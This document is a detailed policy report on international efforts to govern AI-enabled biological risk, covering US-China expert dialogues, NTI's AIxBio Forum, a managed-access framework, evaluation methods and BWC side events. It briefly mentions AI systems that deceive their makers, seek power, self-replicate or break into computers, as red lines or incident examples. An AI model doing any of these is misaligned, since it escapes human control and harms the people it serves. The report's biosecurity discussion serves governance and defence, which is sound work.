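| Awareness and training | 1–3 | Train specialists, work with developers on risk assessment, and encourage investors to make safety training a condition of funding AI start-ups |
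| Evaluation and industry practice | 4–11 | Consult companies on future rules, make safety evaluations regular, and study the risks of open release |
| National governance | 12–16 | Adopt a national policy, choose a lead agency, and set rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA |
| International cooperation | 17–20 | Strengthen the BWC, explore possible agreements, name contact points and share information about threats |

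The heading of the last group refers to "chem-bio threats", but all four recommendations in it concern biology. The American participants had included chemical weapons in their plans in 2024, but the text does not otherwise address them.

Numbers 4 to 8 deal with evaluations. Under number 4, governments would discuss codes of conduct and any necessary regulations with companies. These should include standards for testing models before release and thresholds based on what a model can do. Number 5 prioritizes capabilities that could lead to global harm. Number 6 is firmer because governments would require regular evaluations for such capabilities. They would also consider what should happen when testers find one.

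Under number 7, governments should be able to run or oversee red-team exercises, in which specialists try to misuse a model, and should have other specialists repair the weaknesses. Testers should not confirm a danger by making a dangerous organism, and may need harmless substitute experiments instead. Under number 8, models should be tested together with the robots and other tools they work with. A model might seem safe by itself but help an attacker who connects it to a cloud laboratory, a combination that also worried the OPCW's experts.

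None of these five recommendations includes a specific test or threshold, so the United States and China could each adopt all of them and still disagree about whether the same model was dangerous.

Number 10 is the most cautious. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training, cannot recall them. INHR's drafters ask governments to analyse the benefits and risks, and to consider when regulation "might be appropriate". Their one concrete example is limiting access to the weights of certain models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Chinese endorsers had a reason to avoid anything stronger. DeepSeek's open model of January 2025 confirmed that Chinese AI was globally competitive, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Many academic biologists in any country would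 also object to limits on open publication.

Number 16 is much more specific: governments should establish screening policies for companies that make DNA and RNA, for their customers, and for manufacturers of desktop machines that make short stretches of DNA. The machines matter because their owners can make DNA without placing an order that a company could check. The policies could include checks on customers' identities and the sequences they order. Screening is easier to agree on than limits on AI models because it doesn't require either country to restrict its AI developers.

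The international recommendations add less. Under number 17, governments would consider a way to give BWC members scientific advice on AI, which delegations in Geneva were already negotiating. It omits verification, a more divisive part of the same negotiations. Number 18 is only a call for dialogues to investigate possible agreements. Under number 19, each government would name an official contact for other governments on the safety of AI in biology, and under number 20, governments would share threat information to help prevent terrorism. The recommendations do not explain how a government could warn others about a weakness in one of its own companies' models without also telling attackers or competitors.

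### Who endorsed the recommendations

The copy on the UN's website for disarmament meetings lists 14 endorsers. Besides the Tianjin and Johns Hopkins centres, they include Concordia AI, IBBIS, Sentinel Bio, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the United Services Institution of India and a trade and development centre in Guinea and Switzerland. A copy that INHR had online in May 2026 lists 15. It adds Pour Demain, of Belgium and Switzerland, and AI Safety Asia, of Hong Kong. It drops St Petersburg State University, the only Russian endorser, and INHR gives no reason for the removal. The recommendations are the same in both copies.

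Neither list includes a frontier developer, ministry, government AI safety institute or major DNA supplier. CNAS experts helped with the drafting, but CNAS is not listed because it does not endorse documents as an institution. The dialogue has members from the private sector, so the drafters may have heard from developers, but the companies that would have to carry out the evaluations have not publicly accepted them.

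### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Computer scientists lead a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first meeting in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. In their first statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the scientists warned that AI might soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction.

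In Beijing in March 2024, IDAIS participants proposed five red lines for AI. Under the one on weapons, no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. This covers nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. The other four concern systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, carry out cyberattacks or deceive their makers. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), governments should register the most powerful models, and developers should have to prove that their systems will not cross the lines. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets.

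The red line on weapons is harder to apply than to endorse. For example, whether Anthropic's Mythos 5 crossed it depends on whether the model is judged without its safeguards or as customers use it, and on how much help to attackers counts as substantial. The Beijing signatories settled neither question. Six months later in Venice, they proposed that developers show their own national authorities that their systems would stay within the red lines, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. American and Chinese authorities could still apply different standards.

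IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists the signatories of the Shanghai statement and the three earlier statements.

| Meeting | Main subject | Companies training large AI models, with staff among the signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Risks from advanced AI | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | Zhipu AI, ByteDance |
| Venice, September 2024 | International institutions and proof of safety | Anthropic, Zhipu AI |
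| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI systems and loss of control | Anthropic, StepFun |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Unclear |

Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba signed any of the first four statements. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but he is also a professor at New York University, and his signature does not commit the company. Zhipu's chief executive signed the red lines in Beijing, which is better evidence of a company's position.

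IDAIS has unusually good access to Chinese officials. The day after agreeing the red lines, the scientists presented them to senior officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the developer 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes the officials as enthusiastic, though this is the organisers' own account. Three signatories (Yao, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and government adviser Xue Lan) are also leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025. Singer and colleagues found that the association mainly represents China abroad and advises the government, and does not test models itself. Some of its member institutions do, including for whether a model could advise users on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

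The London meeting, at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, produced IDAIS's most detailed proposals on biology. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founders among the signatories. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is more demanding than INHR's recommendations in several ways:

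- DNA screening should be comprehensive and mandatory, and governments should coordinate it as an immediate priority.
- Until other defences improve, only vetted users should have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets.
- Developers of open-weight models should filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data.
- Government authorities should be able to test potentially dangerous models early, under a system of tiers like the safety levels for biological laboratories.

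The signatories concede that filtering alone is not a lasting solution, but they think it could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. The players in NTI's Munich exercise had given data controls the least support, but they were considering biodesign tools. The London proposal concerns frontier open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

As evidence, the signatories cite controlled studies in which AI helped people write virology protocols, and AI systems that outperform PhD-level experts on laboratory troubleshooting. They write that, by mid-2025, AI could assist non-experts with "some steps of laboratory work". This careful wording is compatible with the randomised trial of novices that found no significant difference on its main measure. Neither the troubleshooting results nor the help with protocols shows that a beginner could complete an attack.

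The English and Chinese versions differ in one place. In the English text, trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, while the official Chinese translation gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This does not affect the recommendations, but it is an awkward mistake in a text meant to show agreement. The London signatories also did not mention the BWC, which the 2024 red line had covered.

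### Biological and chemical weapons in other dialogues

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, held four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. Their joint summary, CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is about military AI and does not mention biological or chemical weapons. In one scenario, software mistakes a civilian ship for a military target, and another concerns responsibility for AI-enabled weapons on land. The participants, who included people from technology companies, discussed how to avoid escalation and exchange information about incidents.

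A U.S.-China dialogue on the digital economy came slightly closer to the subject. Its eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, led to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The agreement mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks once, to explain what Americans mean by "AI security". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so the two sides could agree to discuss it but mean different things. The participants also recommended joint research on AI in biotechnology, which they treated as not very sensitive for national security. INHR's working group would probably have disagreed, at least about models trained on data about dangerous pathogens.

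Participants' better knowledge of biology did not change this. The Chinese delegation included Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who had taken part in NTI's Munich exercise that February. But the agenda mostly covered semiconductors, trade and wireless networks, and none of the eight Americans worked for a frontier developer.

A partial exception is the dialogue on AI and national security that CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have run since October 2019. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* presents work by the dialogue's members on military uses of AI. By July 2026, participants on a Brookings podcast counted biological risks among the two countries' shared concerns. A CISS publication also includes biological research among the areas where AI could cause harm across borders. Both the podcast and the publication mention biology as one item in a list,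 without proposals as specific as INHR's.

### What participants cannot share

Participants in these dialogues discuss principles and testing methods more readily than individual models. This is partly because of commercial secrecy and information hazards, as in NTI's Forum, but talks between Americans and Chinese also face legal limits. American export rules can treat sharing controlled technical information with a foreign national as an export, even in conversation, although they generally exempt information that is already public. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security, so a Chinese engineer who described an unpublished weakness in a model could be taking a personal risk.

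The rules also change. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access by Chinese companies, according to CNAS. So organisers need fresh legal advice before arranging anything more technical than a conversation, such as a joint model test. The evaluation group that NTI runs with Concordia AI avoids much of the problem by allowing only public information.

Participants assume that intelligence services are also interested in the meetings. The former official told DefenseScoop that someone at every meeting was probably assigned to collect information on the Americans. The official did not object, because a report through intelligence channels might get the Americans' message to Beijing faster. That reasoning applies to an argument about weapons testing, which the speaker wants the other government to hear, but not to details of how to get around a model's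 safeguards.

Testing methods seem a safer subject. The Diplomat (2024) published an argument that the two countries could share standards and procedures for testing civilian AI, and that leaving security out would make the talks more candid. This is harder in biology, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may show an attacker which steps matter. Experts can still compare how they choose testers or report results without exchanging the test questions. Participants in the digital economy dialogue suggested a similar compromise, in which each country keeps its own standards but uses methods whose results the other can interpret.

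### The official dialogue announced in September 2026

Unofficial participants hoped from the start to influence official talks. One told DefenseScoop that Presidents Biden and Xi would probably not have taken up AI at their November 2023 summit without Track II meetings. The American team met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to see them again afterwards. This shows that there was a channel to government. The claim about the summit is much weaker evidence, because it comes from an anonymous participant with a reason to think the work mattered. By October 2025 the digital economy group described Track II as often "the only functioning venue" for substantive discussion.

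Official talks resumed in 2026. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, analysts had said beforehand that both leaders were worried about biological weapons designed with AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations in September.

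After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to report AI incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both plans, but said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The White House did not say when the channel would start. It also did not say which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

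Some Track II participants have since commented on how the channel might work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a member of the American delegation in the digital economy dialogue, suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country should trigger a notification. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both examples involve computers, and the other country would notice the damage. A biological warning might have to come much earlier, for instance when a company finds that a user has obtained help with a pathogen. The other government would not know about this unless somebody told it.

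The channel could carry out part of INHR's recommendations 19 and 20, but only if the two governments decide that it covers biology. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the American think tank IAPS, recommends that they begin with shared definitions of risks and incidents and include industry representatives in technical subgroups. Politics may prevent such detailed work. CISS warned that American sanctions and export controls, and the reactions to them, could undermine the dialogue. It also noted that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda, which left Washington to propose many of the topics.

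No public account of the November round appears to have come out by early December 2026. Outsiders therefore do not know whether it took place or whether the two governments have discussed biological weapons in the new dialogue.

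## What the AIxBio Global Forum published, 2025 to 2026

The AIxBio Global Forum published a statement on the risks in July 2025 and two surveys of the technology in the spring of 2026. In August 2026, NTI and Concordia AI started a group under the Forum to compare how organisations test AI models. NTI also published a framework for deciding who should have access to biological AI models, though not in the Forum's name.

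### The statement of July 2025

More than 35 experts signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which NTI developed in association with the Forum. They argue that AI could help someone cause a biological catastrophe by making an attack easier to carry out, increasing the maximum harm it could do, and weakening defences against it.

The barriers are mostly a lack of knowledge. AI could explain how to design, build and release a dangerous organism and help with troubleshooting, so an attacker could work faster and with less expertise. The ceiling is what even an expert could achieve. With AI tools, an attacker might design a pathogen more virulent or transmissible than any in nature. The signatories were unsure about the timing but thought this could be feasible "within the next few years" without adequate safeguards. AI-designed organisms might also defeat existing defences by escaping disease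 surveillance, resisting medicines or getting past the screening of DNA orders. The signatories added that weaker defences would make biological weapons look more useful to an attacker.

The randomised trial of novices, published seven months later, provides evidence about the barriers but not the ceiling. On the ceiling, the signatories wrote that AI could already design single molecules such as toxins, and that future models might design the whole genome of a virus. Evo, the model trained on DNA, soon did this in one narrow case. Its developers used it to design 302 new versions of a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of them were viable, according to Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*. They had to adapt the model to that virus and filter its designs. The experiment shows that AI can help write a working viral genome, but provides little evidence about whether it could make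 a human virus more dangerous.

The signatories also worried that an AI agent planning and running research by itself might accidentally create a hazard while pursuing a legitimate scientific goal. The worst case they described was a sophisticated attacker using biological AI tools to make and release a new pathogen, with consequences as bad as Covid-19 or much worse.

After this alarming account, the call to action is mild. It asks governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on governance mechanisms, technical guardrails "and other approaches". NTI made more specific recommendations of its own in NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*:

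- governments and private funders should invest in safeguards for biological AI tools, guided by a comprehensive research agenda;
- public and private funders of the life sciences should consider safety and security when they award money, and work with the Bio Funders Compact;
- governments should promote good practice through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives as it develops.

In its announcement, NTI calls on industry to act, but none of these recommendations includes a task for AI developers. NTI had already written a research agenda and set up the Compact, so it was partly asking for support for its own work.

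The statement does not define which capabilities would be unacceptable, how anyone would measure them, or what a developer should do after finding one. It sets no deadlines and does not mention the BWC. This vagueness probably made it easier to sign. Anjali Gopal of Anthropic could sign it without committing her employer, because NTI lists affiliations for identification only. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University also signed. He had supported a firmer text, the Beijing red lines of March 2024.

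### Two surveys of the technology

The horizon scans are meant to give policymakers, biosecurity experts and developers a common account of what AI can do in biology and what may come next. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, NTI reviews research papers, model tests and company disclosures, and consults 10 to 20 experts, including some from earlier editions. The Forum's working group on horizon scanning then comments on the draft.

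NTI plans a scan every six months, but the first two came out in March and May 2026. The 21 experts consulted for the first gave their views in late 2025, so some of its content was already old when it was published. A third was due around November but does not appear to have come out by early December. Both scans attribute opinions to "some" or "several" experts, without counting them or attaching probabilities to the predictions. They are therefore more useful as a record of recent developments than as forecasts.

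For the first scan, Teran found that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed human virologists on a written test in the virologists' own specialities. Teran also found that six months after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 appeared, an open-source rival achieved comparable results with a quarter of the computing power. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Even if a developer keeps a model private, others may therefore soon build one with similar abilities.

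The main obstacle to better biological AI models was a shortage of good data. Most existing data concern well-studied organisms and common proteins, so the models predict unfamiliar biology poorly. Teran points out that important discoveries and dangerous misuse are both most likely there. The shortage therefore gives some protection against misuse, which will weaken as scientists collect more data.

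The experts disagreed about how much the shortage mattered. One view was that scientists already have enough data and "just need something smart enough to connect the dots", while others thought the data too messy and incomplete for AI to make major advances. Opinions of models such as Evo ranged from revolutionary to disappointing. In one test of how well AI predicts the effects of viral mutations, specialised tools generally beat large general models, but the testers had not given the general models extra training on viruses.

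In the second edition of NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), the experts saw continued refinement rather than fundamental change. The new version of RFdiffusion, an open-source tool for designing proteins, was about ten times faster than its predecessor. Companies were building private data collections in response to the shortage of data. This could keep powerful tools away from attackers, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to learn what the tools can do.

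NTI's account of laboratory automation became more cautious. In the first scan, Teran wrote that cloud laboratories were "dramatically lowering barriers to experimentation". For the second scan, NTI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 experiments through the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. But experts said most cloud laboratories could automate only particular workflows and lacked a human researcher's flexibility.

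A legislator who read only Teran's summary of the second scan would expect one important danger much sooner than NTI predicted in the scan itself. In the scan, NTI expected systems that design molecules, test them and retrain themselves on the results to emerge within two to five years, and warned that their progress could be rapid and hard to reverse. In her summary, Teran lists closed-loop systems with such compounding gains among the developments expected "in the coming months".

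The second scan also had better evidence on whether AI helps people do biology. One study was the trial that found no significant benefit for novices in a laboratory. In another, people with AI completed more laboratory tasks, but the study was too small to rule out chance. A third found that AI helped substantially with biology done on a computer. NTI took the trial as a sign that practical skill remained a significant barrier. Researchers at RAND and SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, later read the trial participants' conversations with the AI and found that it had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. This makes the trial less reassuring, because developers can correct bad advice more easily than a beginner can acquire laboratory skills.

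Several experts criticised how governments and companies use tests of AI models. They said the field had produced many measurements without first deciding how much risk was acceptable, so nobody could turn the results into policy. The same criticism applies to the Forum's statement, which called for safeguards but set no red lines.

NTI added a supplement to the second scan because Anthropic and OpenAI released major models after the interviews ended. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 30 per cent of a set of bioinformatics problems that an expert panel could not. Both companies judged that their models could meaningfully help people with some technical background, but could not give expert-level help with a novel catastrophic weapon. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected cybersecurity partners, mainly because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Within days there were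 reports that unauthorised people had gained access.

### A framework for managed access

The Forum's working group on biodesign tools discussed managed access in 2024 but has not published a framework in its own name. In January 2026, NTI published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 people and an online workshop. Several Forum members contributed, but Carter and Butchello state that they alone wrote the paper. Carter and colleagues had proposed a written framework in their 2024 report.

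The framework requires fewer checks on people who use a model online through an application programming interface (API) than on people who download it, because a developer loses control of a model once someone downloads it. With an API, the model stays on its host's computers, and the host can watch for unusual requests and refuse dangerous ones.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
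|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learned from proteins or genomes across many forms of life, with no laboratory tests of its results | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity, but is unlikely to work for other viruses | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
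| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experiments to confirm what different variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

A scientist would need little more than a working email address and an affiliation with a suitable institution to use the gene-therapy model online. To download it, the scientist would also have to confirm their identity, for example in a video call, and show a link to the scientific community, such as publications. For a high-risk model, the developer might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the project.

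The hardest step is assigning the risk level, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there is no established method for doing so. They describe how someone could misuse eight types of tool, and list features that might justify a higher level, such as new experimental data or the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature. Developers would apply this guidance largely by themselves, and they have reason to choose a low level because many journals and funders expect open publication. A developer who wrongly puts a model at level 1 cannot correct the mistake after releasing it.

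RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a calculator that RAND is building to help developers assess their own tools. In an earlier study, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, placed 13 of 57 tools in their category of highest concern and wanted another 15 assessed case by case. The proportion of highest concern is probably lower among all biological AI models, because the 57 were state-of-the-art tools.

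Checks on users could also exclude legitimate scientists. Carter and Butchello warn that the usual signs of legitimacy favour scientists at rich, established institutions, particularly over those in the Global South. For this reason, one interviewee wanted a human to review applications. But an API could widen access, since users would not need powerful computers or the skill to install a model. Some foreign scientists might still avoid a US government platform, and one interviewee said scientists might fear that revealing their research interests would make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

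Carter and Butchello name no adopters of the framework, as expected in the paper that introduced it. They describe similar arrangements that began independently. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online but gives the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users. Microsoft worked with IBBIS to control access to data from a study of how AI-designed sequences get past DNA screening. CEPI has committed to a platform for its own tools. The Irish Times (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also vet users who want advanced capabilities. Managed access is therefore becoming more common, but these examples do not show that NTI's framework is the reason.

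When it announced the framework, NTI said it would develop clearer risk levels and look into building a demonstration platform with technical partners. The working group's other main subject in 2024 was recording how a user arrived at a design. That work led to a more detailed proposal, which NTI published in August 2025 as a white paper by Douglas Densmore and colleagues on how to exchange this information.

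Yassif also wants managed access to cover some training data. Like the players in Munich, she thinks removing published data would be futile, but she argues that scientists have yet to generate most of the data that future biological AI models will need. Developers and funders could therefore decide who may use new datasets before anyone releases them. She leaves open whether the controls should cover only data on human pathogens or a wider range of biology.

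### The group that compares evaluations

The Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice deals with part of the problem that experts raised in the second scan. NTI and Concordia AI convene it, with technical advice from SecureBio, which has considerable experience. SecureBio (2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office chose it in February 2026 to develop tests of biological threats, and that it had earlier won a similar contract from the US government. But it also has an interest in the outcome, because the group may compare SecureBio's methods with those of other organisations.

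Members do not test or certify models, and they do not decide whether a company should release one. They study how organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States carry out such tests. The work has four parts:

- Comparability: members will identify what must be the same in two tests before anyone can compare the scores, and what evaluators need to report so that others can repeat their work.
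- Relevance to biological risk: they will match tests to published accounts of how an attack might happen, and ask whether the ability being tested would remove a real obstacle for the attacker.
- Quality of the tests: they will examine whether a test measures what its designers intended and gives consistent results. They will also ask whether the model saw the questions during training, and whether the test has become too easy to distinguish between models.
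- Use in decisions: they will specify what further evidence a company or government needs before it relies on a result to change safeguards, restrict access or release a model.

Capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations and uplift studies answer different questions, though people often confuse them. A low score in a capability evaluation is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the test could have detected that ability and the testers got the best performance they could from the model. A safeguard evaluation measures whether controls prevent the model from giving harmful help under particular conditions. A model that refuses every dangerous request would do well, but might still be able to help if someone removed the controls. The result of an uplift study depends on who takes part, what they attempt and whether there are enough participants to detect a meaningful difference.

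NTI expects four initial products, including a research agenda and a classification of evaluations that shows what each type can and cannot establish. The classification will build on existing ones, such as the Frontier Model Forum's, which sorts biological tests of AI by method and subject. The group also plans a standard template for reporting results.

The remaining product is an exercise in which every participant receives the same test result and decides what to do about safeguards, deployment and release. If their decisions differ, they will try to find out whether they interpreted the evidence differently, imagined different attackers or applied different thresholds. This could show governments where they disagree, but the group does not plan to set a common threshold. None of the four products appears to have come out by early December 2026.

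### An invented example of two scores for one model

Some AI models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before it answers. NTI mentions that choosing "high" instead of "max" can change a model's score, and that evaluators do not always report the setting. The following example, with invented organisations and numbers, shows how omitting the setting could mislead people.

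A European and a Chinese evaluator test the same model on the same public set of 200 written questions about failed laboratory experiments. The European evaluator scores it at 58 per cent and the Chinese evaluator at 71 per cent. A completed reporting template suggests a simpler explanation than the developer having changed the model between tests, or one evaluator having been careless or biased.

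| Reporting field | European evaluator | Chinese evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model X, version 1 | Model X, version 1 |
| Reasoning effort | High | Max |
| Instructions, tools and safeguards | Standard instructions, no tools, safeguards off | Standard instructions, no tools, safeguards off |
| Procedure | 200 questions, one attempt at each, same answer key | 200 questions, one attempt at each, same answer key |
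| Result | 116 correct (58 per cent) | 142 correct (71 per cent) |
| Limitations | Written answers only; no laboratory work | Written answers only; no laboratory work |

The version field rules out an update to the model, and the fields for instructions and procedure show that both evaluators gave the same test in the same way. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap of 13 percentage points, which has a margin of error of about 9 points if the questions are a random sample of possible ones. Reasoning effort is therefore the probable cause, which the European evaluator could confirm by repeating the test at "max". If the evaluators had also given the model different tools, they would have to change one setting at a time to separate the effects.

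The difference could matter if a government required stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 65 per cent. Model X would need them according to the Chinese result but not the European one, although neither evaluator made a mistake. If customers can select "max", the higher score better indicates what the model can do for a determined user.

Both evaluators tested a model on written questions, without any people in a laboratory, so neither score measures biological risk or shows how much the model would help an attacker. To estimate that help, the evaluators would have to specify who the attacker is, what that person can already do and which obstacle the model would remove. Thirteen more correct answers per hundred would make little difference to someone who cannot obtain a pathogen or keep cells alive. They might matter more to a trained biologist whose experiments keep failing,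 but finding out would require an uplift study with suitable participants. The evaluators also switched the safeguards off, so the scores do not show how much help an ordinary customer would get.

### What the group can learn from public information

The group may add little because it is confined to public information. NTI does not allow members to share confidential evidence, even anonymously. Any competent researcher can read and compare the published tests, and the Frontier Model Forum and RAND have already published guidance on the subject. The membership is also secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the largest developers take part or whether members are judging methods that their own employers sell.

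The restriction to public information is easier to defend. Teran reported growing concern among scientists and biosecurity experts that export controls might apply to evaluations of AI models, and keeping to published material reduces this legal risk. A group that exchanged confidential results could help its members more, but it would probably have to leave out either the Americans or the Chinese, and it would not explain why Chinese and Western evaluators reach different conclusions about the same model.

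Public information is also enough for much of the planned work. In the invented example, the evaluators could solve the puzzle by reporting one harmless setting, without revealing a dangerous question or a company secret. If the group persuades organisations to publish such details routinely, everyone will have more information to use. SecureBio already discloses which versions and settings of a model it was able to test.

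There is less reason to keep the whole membership secret. Some participants may need protection from their governments or employers, but others may not. NTI's page for the wider Forum names the members who wanted their participation made public, including Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University. The evaluation group could do the same and still keep individual remarks confidential. Until it does, outsiders cannot check which members' organisations adopt the reporting template.

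## Side events at Biological Weapons Convention meetings, 2023 to 2026

Few of the diplomats who negotiate on biological weapons appear to take part in NTI's Forum or in the dialogues between American and Chinese experts. Organisers who want to reach them hold side events at BWC meetings in Geneva. In August 2026 the listed speakers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and a Chinese AI laboratory. That week, delegations were negotiating over a scientific advisory body that could later examine AI officially. Public documents show fairly well who was due to speak at these side events, but very little of what anyone said.

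### How a side event works

Governments, UN offices and non-governmental organisations can hold side events. The BWC's Support Unit has a contact person for them, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the programme. UNODA listed 12 events for the Working Group's session of 17 to 21 August 2026. Nine ran from 13:15 to 14:45, between the morning and afternoon negotiations. Two started at 09:00, before negotiations began, and lasted 45 minutes each. The other was a poster exhibition.

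The organisers of a side event choose its subject and speakers and write their own description of it. They can therefore raise matters too new or divisive for the formal agenda. But the event can affect the official text only if a delegate who attended later proposes or supports something as a result.

Side events also compete for an audience. Two ran at once on most lunchtimes that week, so a delegate who went to the American and German event on AI tools missed a discussion with the biotechnology industry. Delegations with only one person in Geneva could attend at most half of the programme, and diplomats also use lunch to bargain privately.

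At least seven side events since August 2025 have dealt with AI.

| Date | Event | Organisers | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2025 | Reducing Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences | NTI | Advance notice |
| 11 December 2025 | AI and the BWC | Unclear | Time and room |
| 15 December 2025 | Modern Tools for Modern Threats | United States | Flyer, official listing and a short comment by an observer |
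| 17 August 2026 | Outbreak Unknown | UNODA and AI Safety Asia | Official listing |
| 19 August 2026 | Strengthening BWC Implementation with AI Tools | United States and Germany | Official listing |
| 20 August 2026 | Frontier AI and Emerging Biological Risk | Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Official listing |
| 21 August 2026 | Applied science and technology tools | UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the BWC's Support Unit | Official listing and the organisers' summary |

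An official listing shows what the organisers planned, but speakers sometimes cancel, and a full panel can have no audience. CBW Events' daily reports, the best independent record of the August session, cover the negotiations but don't describe the side events.

### How the Working Group negotiates

The 2022 Review Conference created the Working Group and gave it seven topics, including scientific developments, verification, and cooperation on the peaceful uses of biology. The group works by consensus and has 15 days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025. But in December 2025 delegations ran out of time on page 21 of a 29-page draft and agreed to continue in 2026, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

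The chair, Ambassador Meyer, writes the draft and marks it in colours:

- green for text that delegations have agreed in a formal session;
- yellow for text that they have agreed in informal consultations but not yet confirmed;
- no colour for text that they have not agreed, with square brackets around proposals still in dispute.

Even green text is provisional. Delegations accept it *ad referendum*, which here means on the assumption that they will later agree to the whole document. If a delegation accepted a paragraph on scientific advice in August and then rejected the report in December because of a passage on trade, it would no longer be bound by the paragraph.

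The informal agreements proved fragile. On the first morning of the August 2026 session, Meyer asked delegations to confirm the yellow text, and one objected to the first paragraph. Others followed, and Meyer asked why they had accepted wording in private that they could not accept in public. After a crowded small-group meeting achieved little, he adjourned early and told delegates to go home and consider whether they wanted to be serious.

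The session went better after that. According to CBW Events, the Support Unit calculated that 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow by the end, whereas about half had been green the previous December. This figure does not reflect how difficult the remaining text is. Meyer had set aside three of the hardest subjects so that work on the others could continue: whether the new bodies must decide by consensus, what role the annual meeting of States Parties should have, and economic sanctions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes a deep dispute over transfer controls. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that could contribute to weapons.

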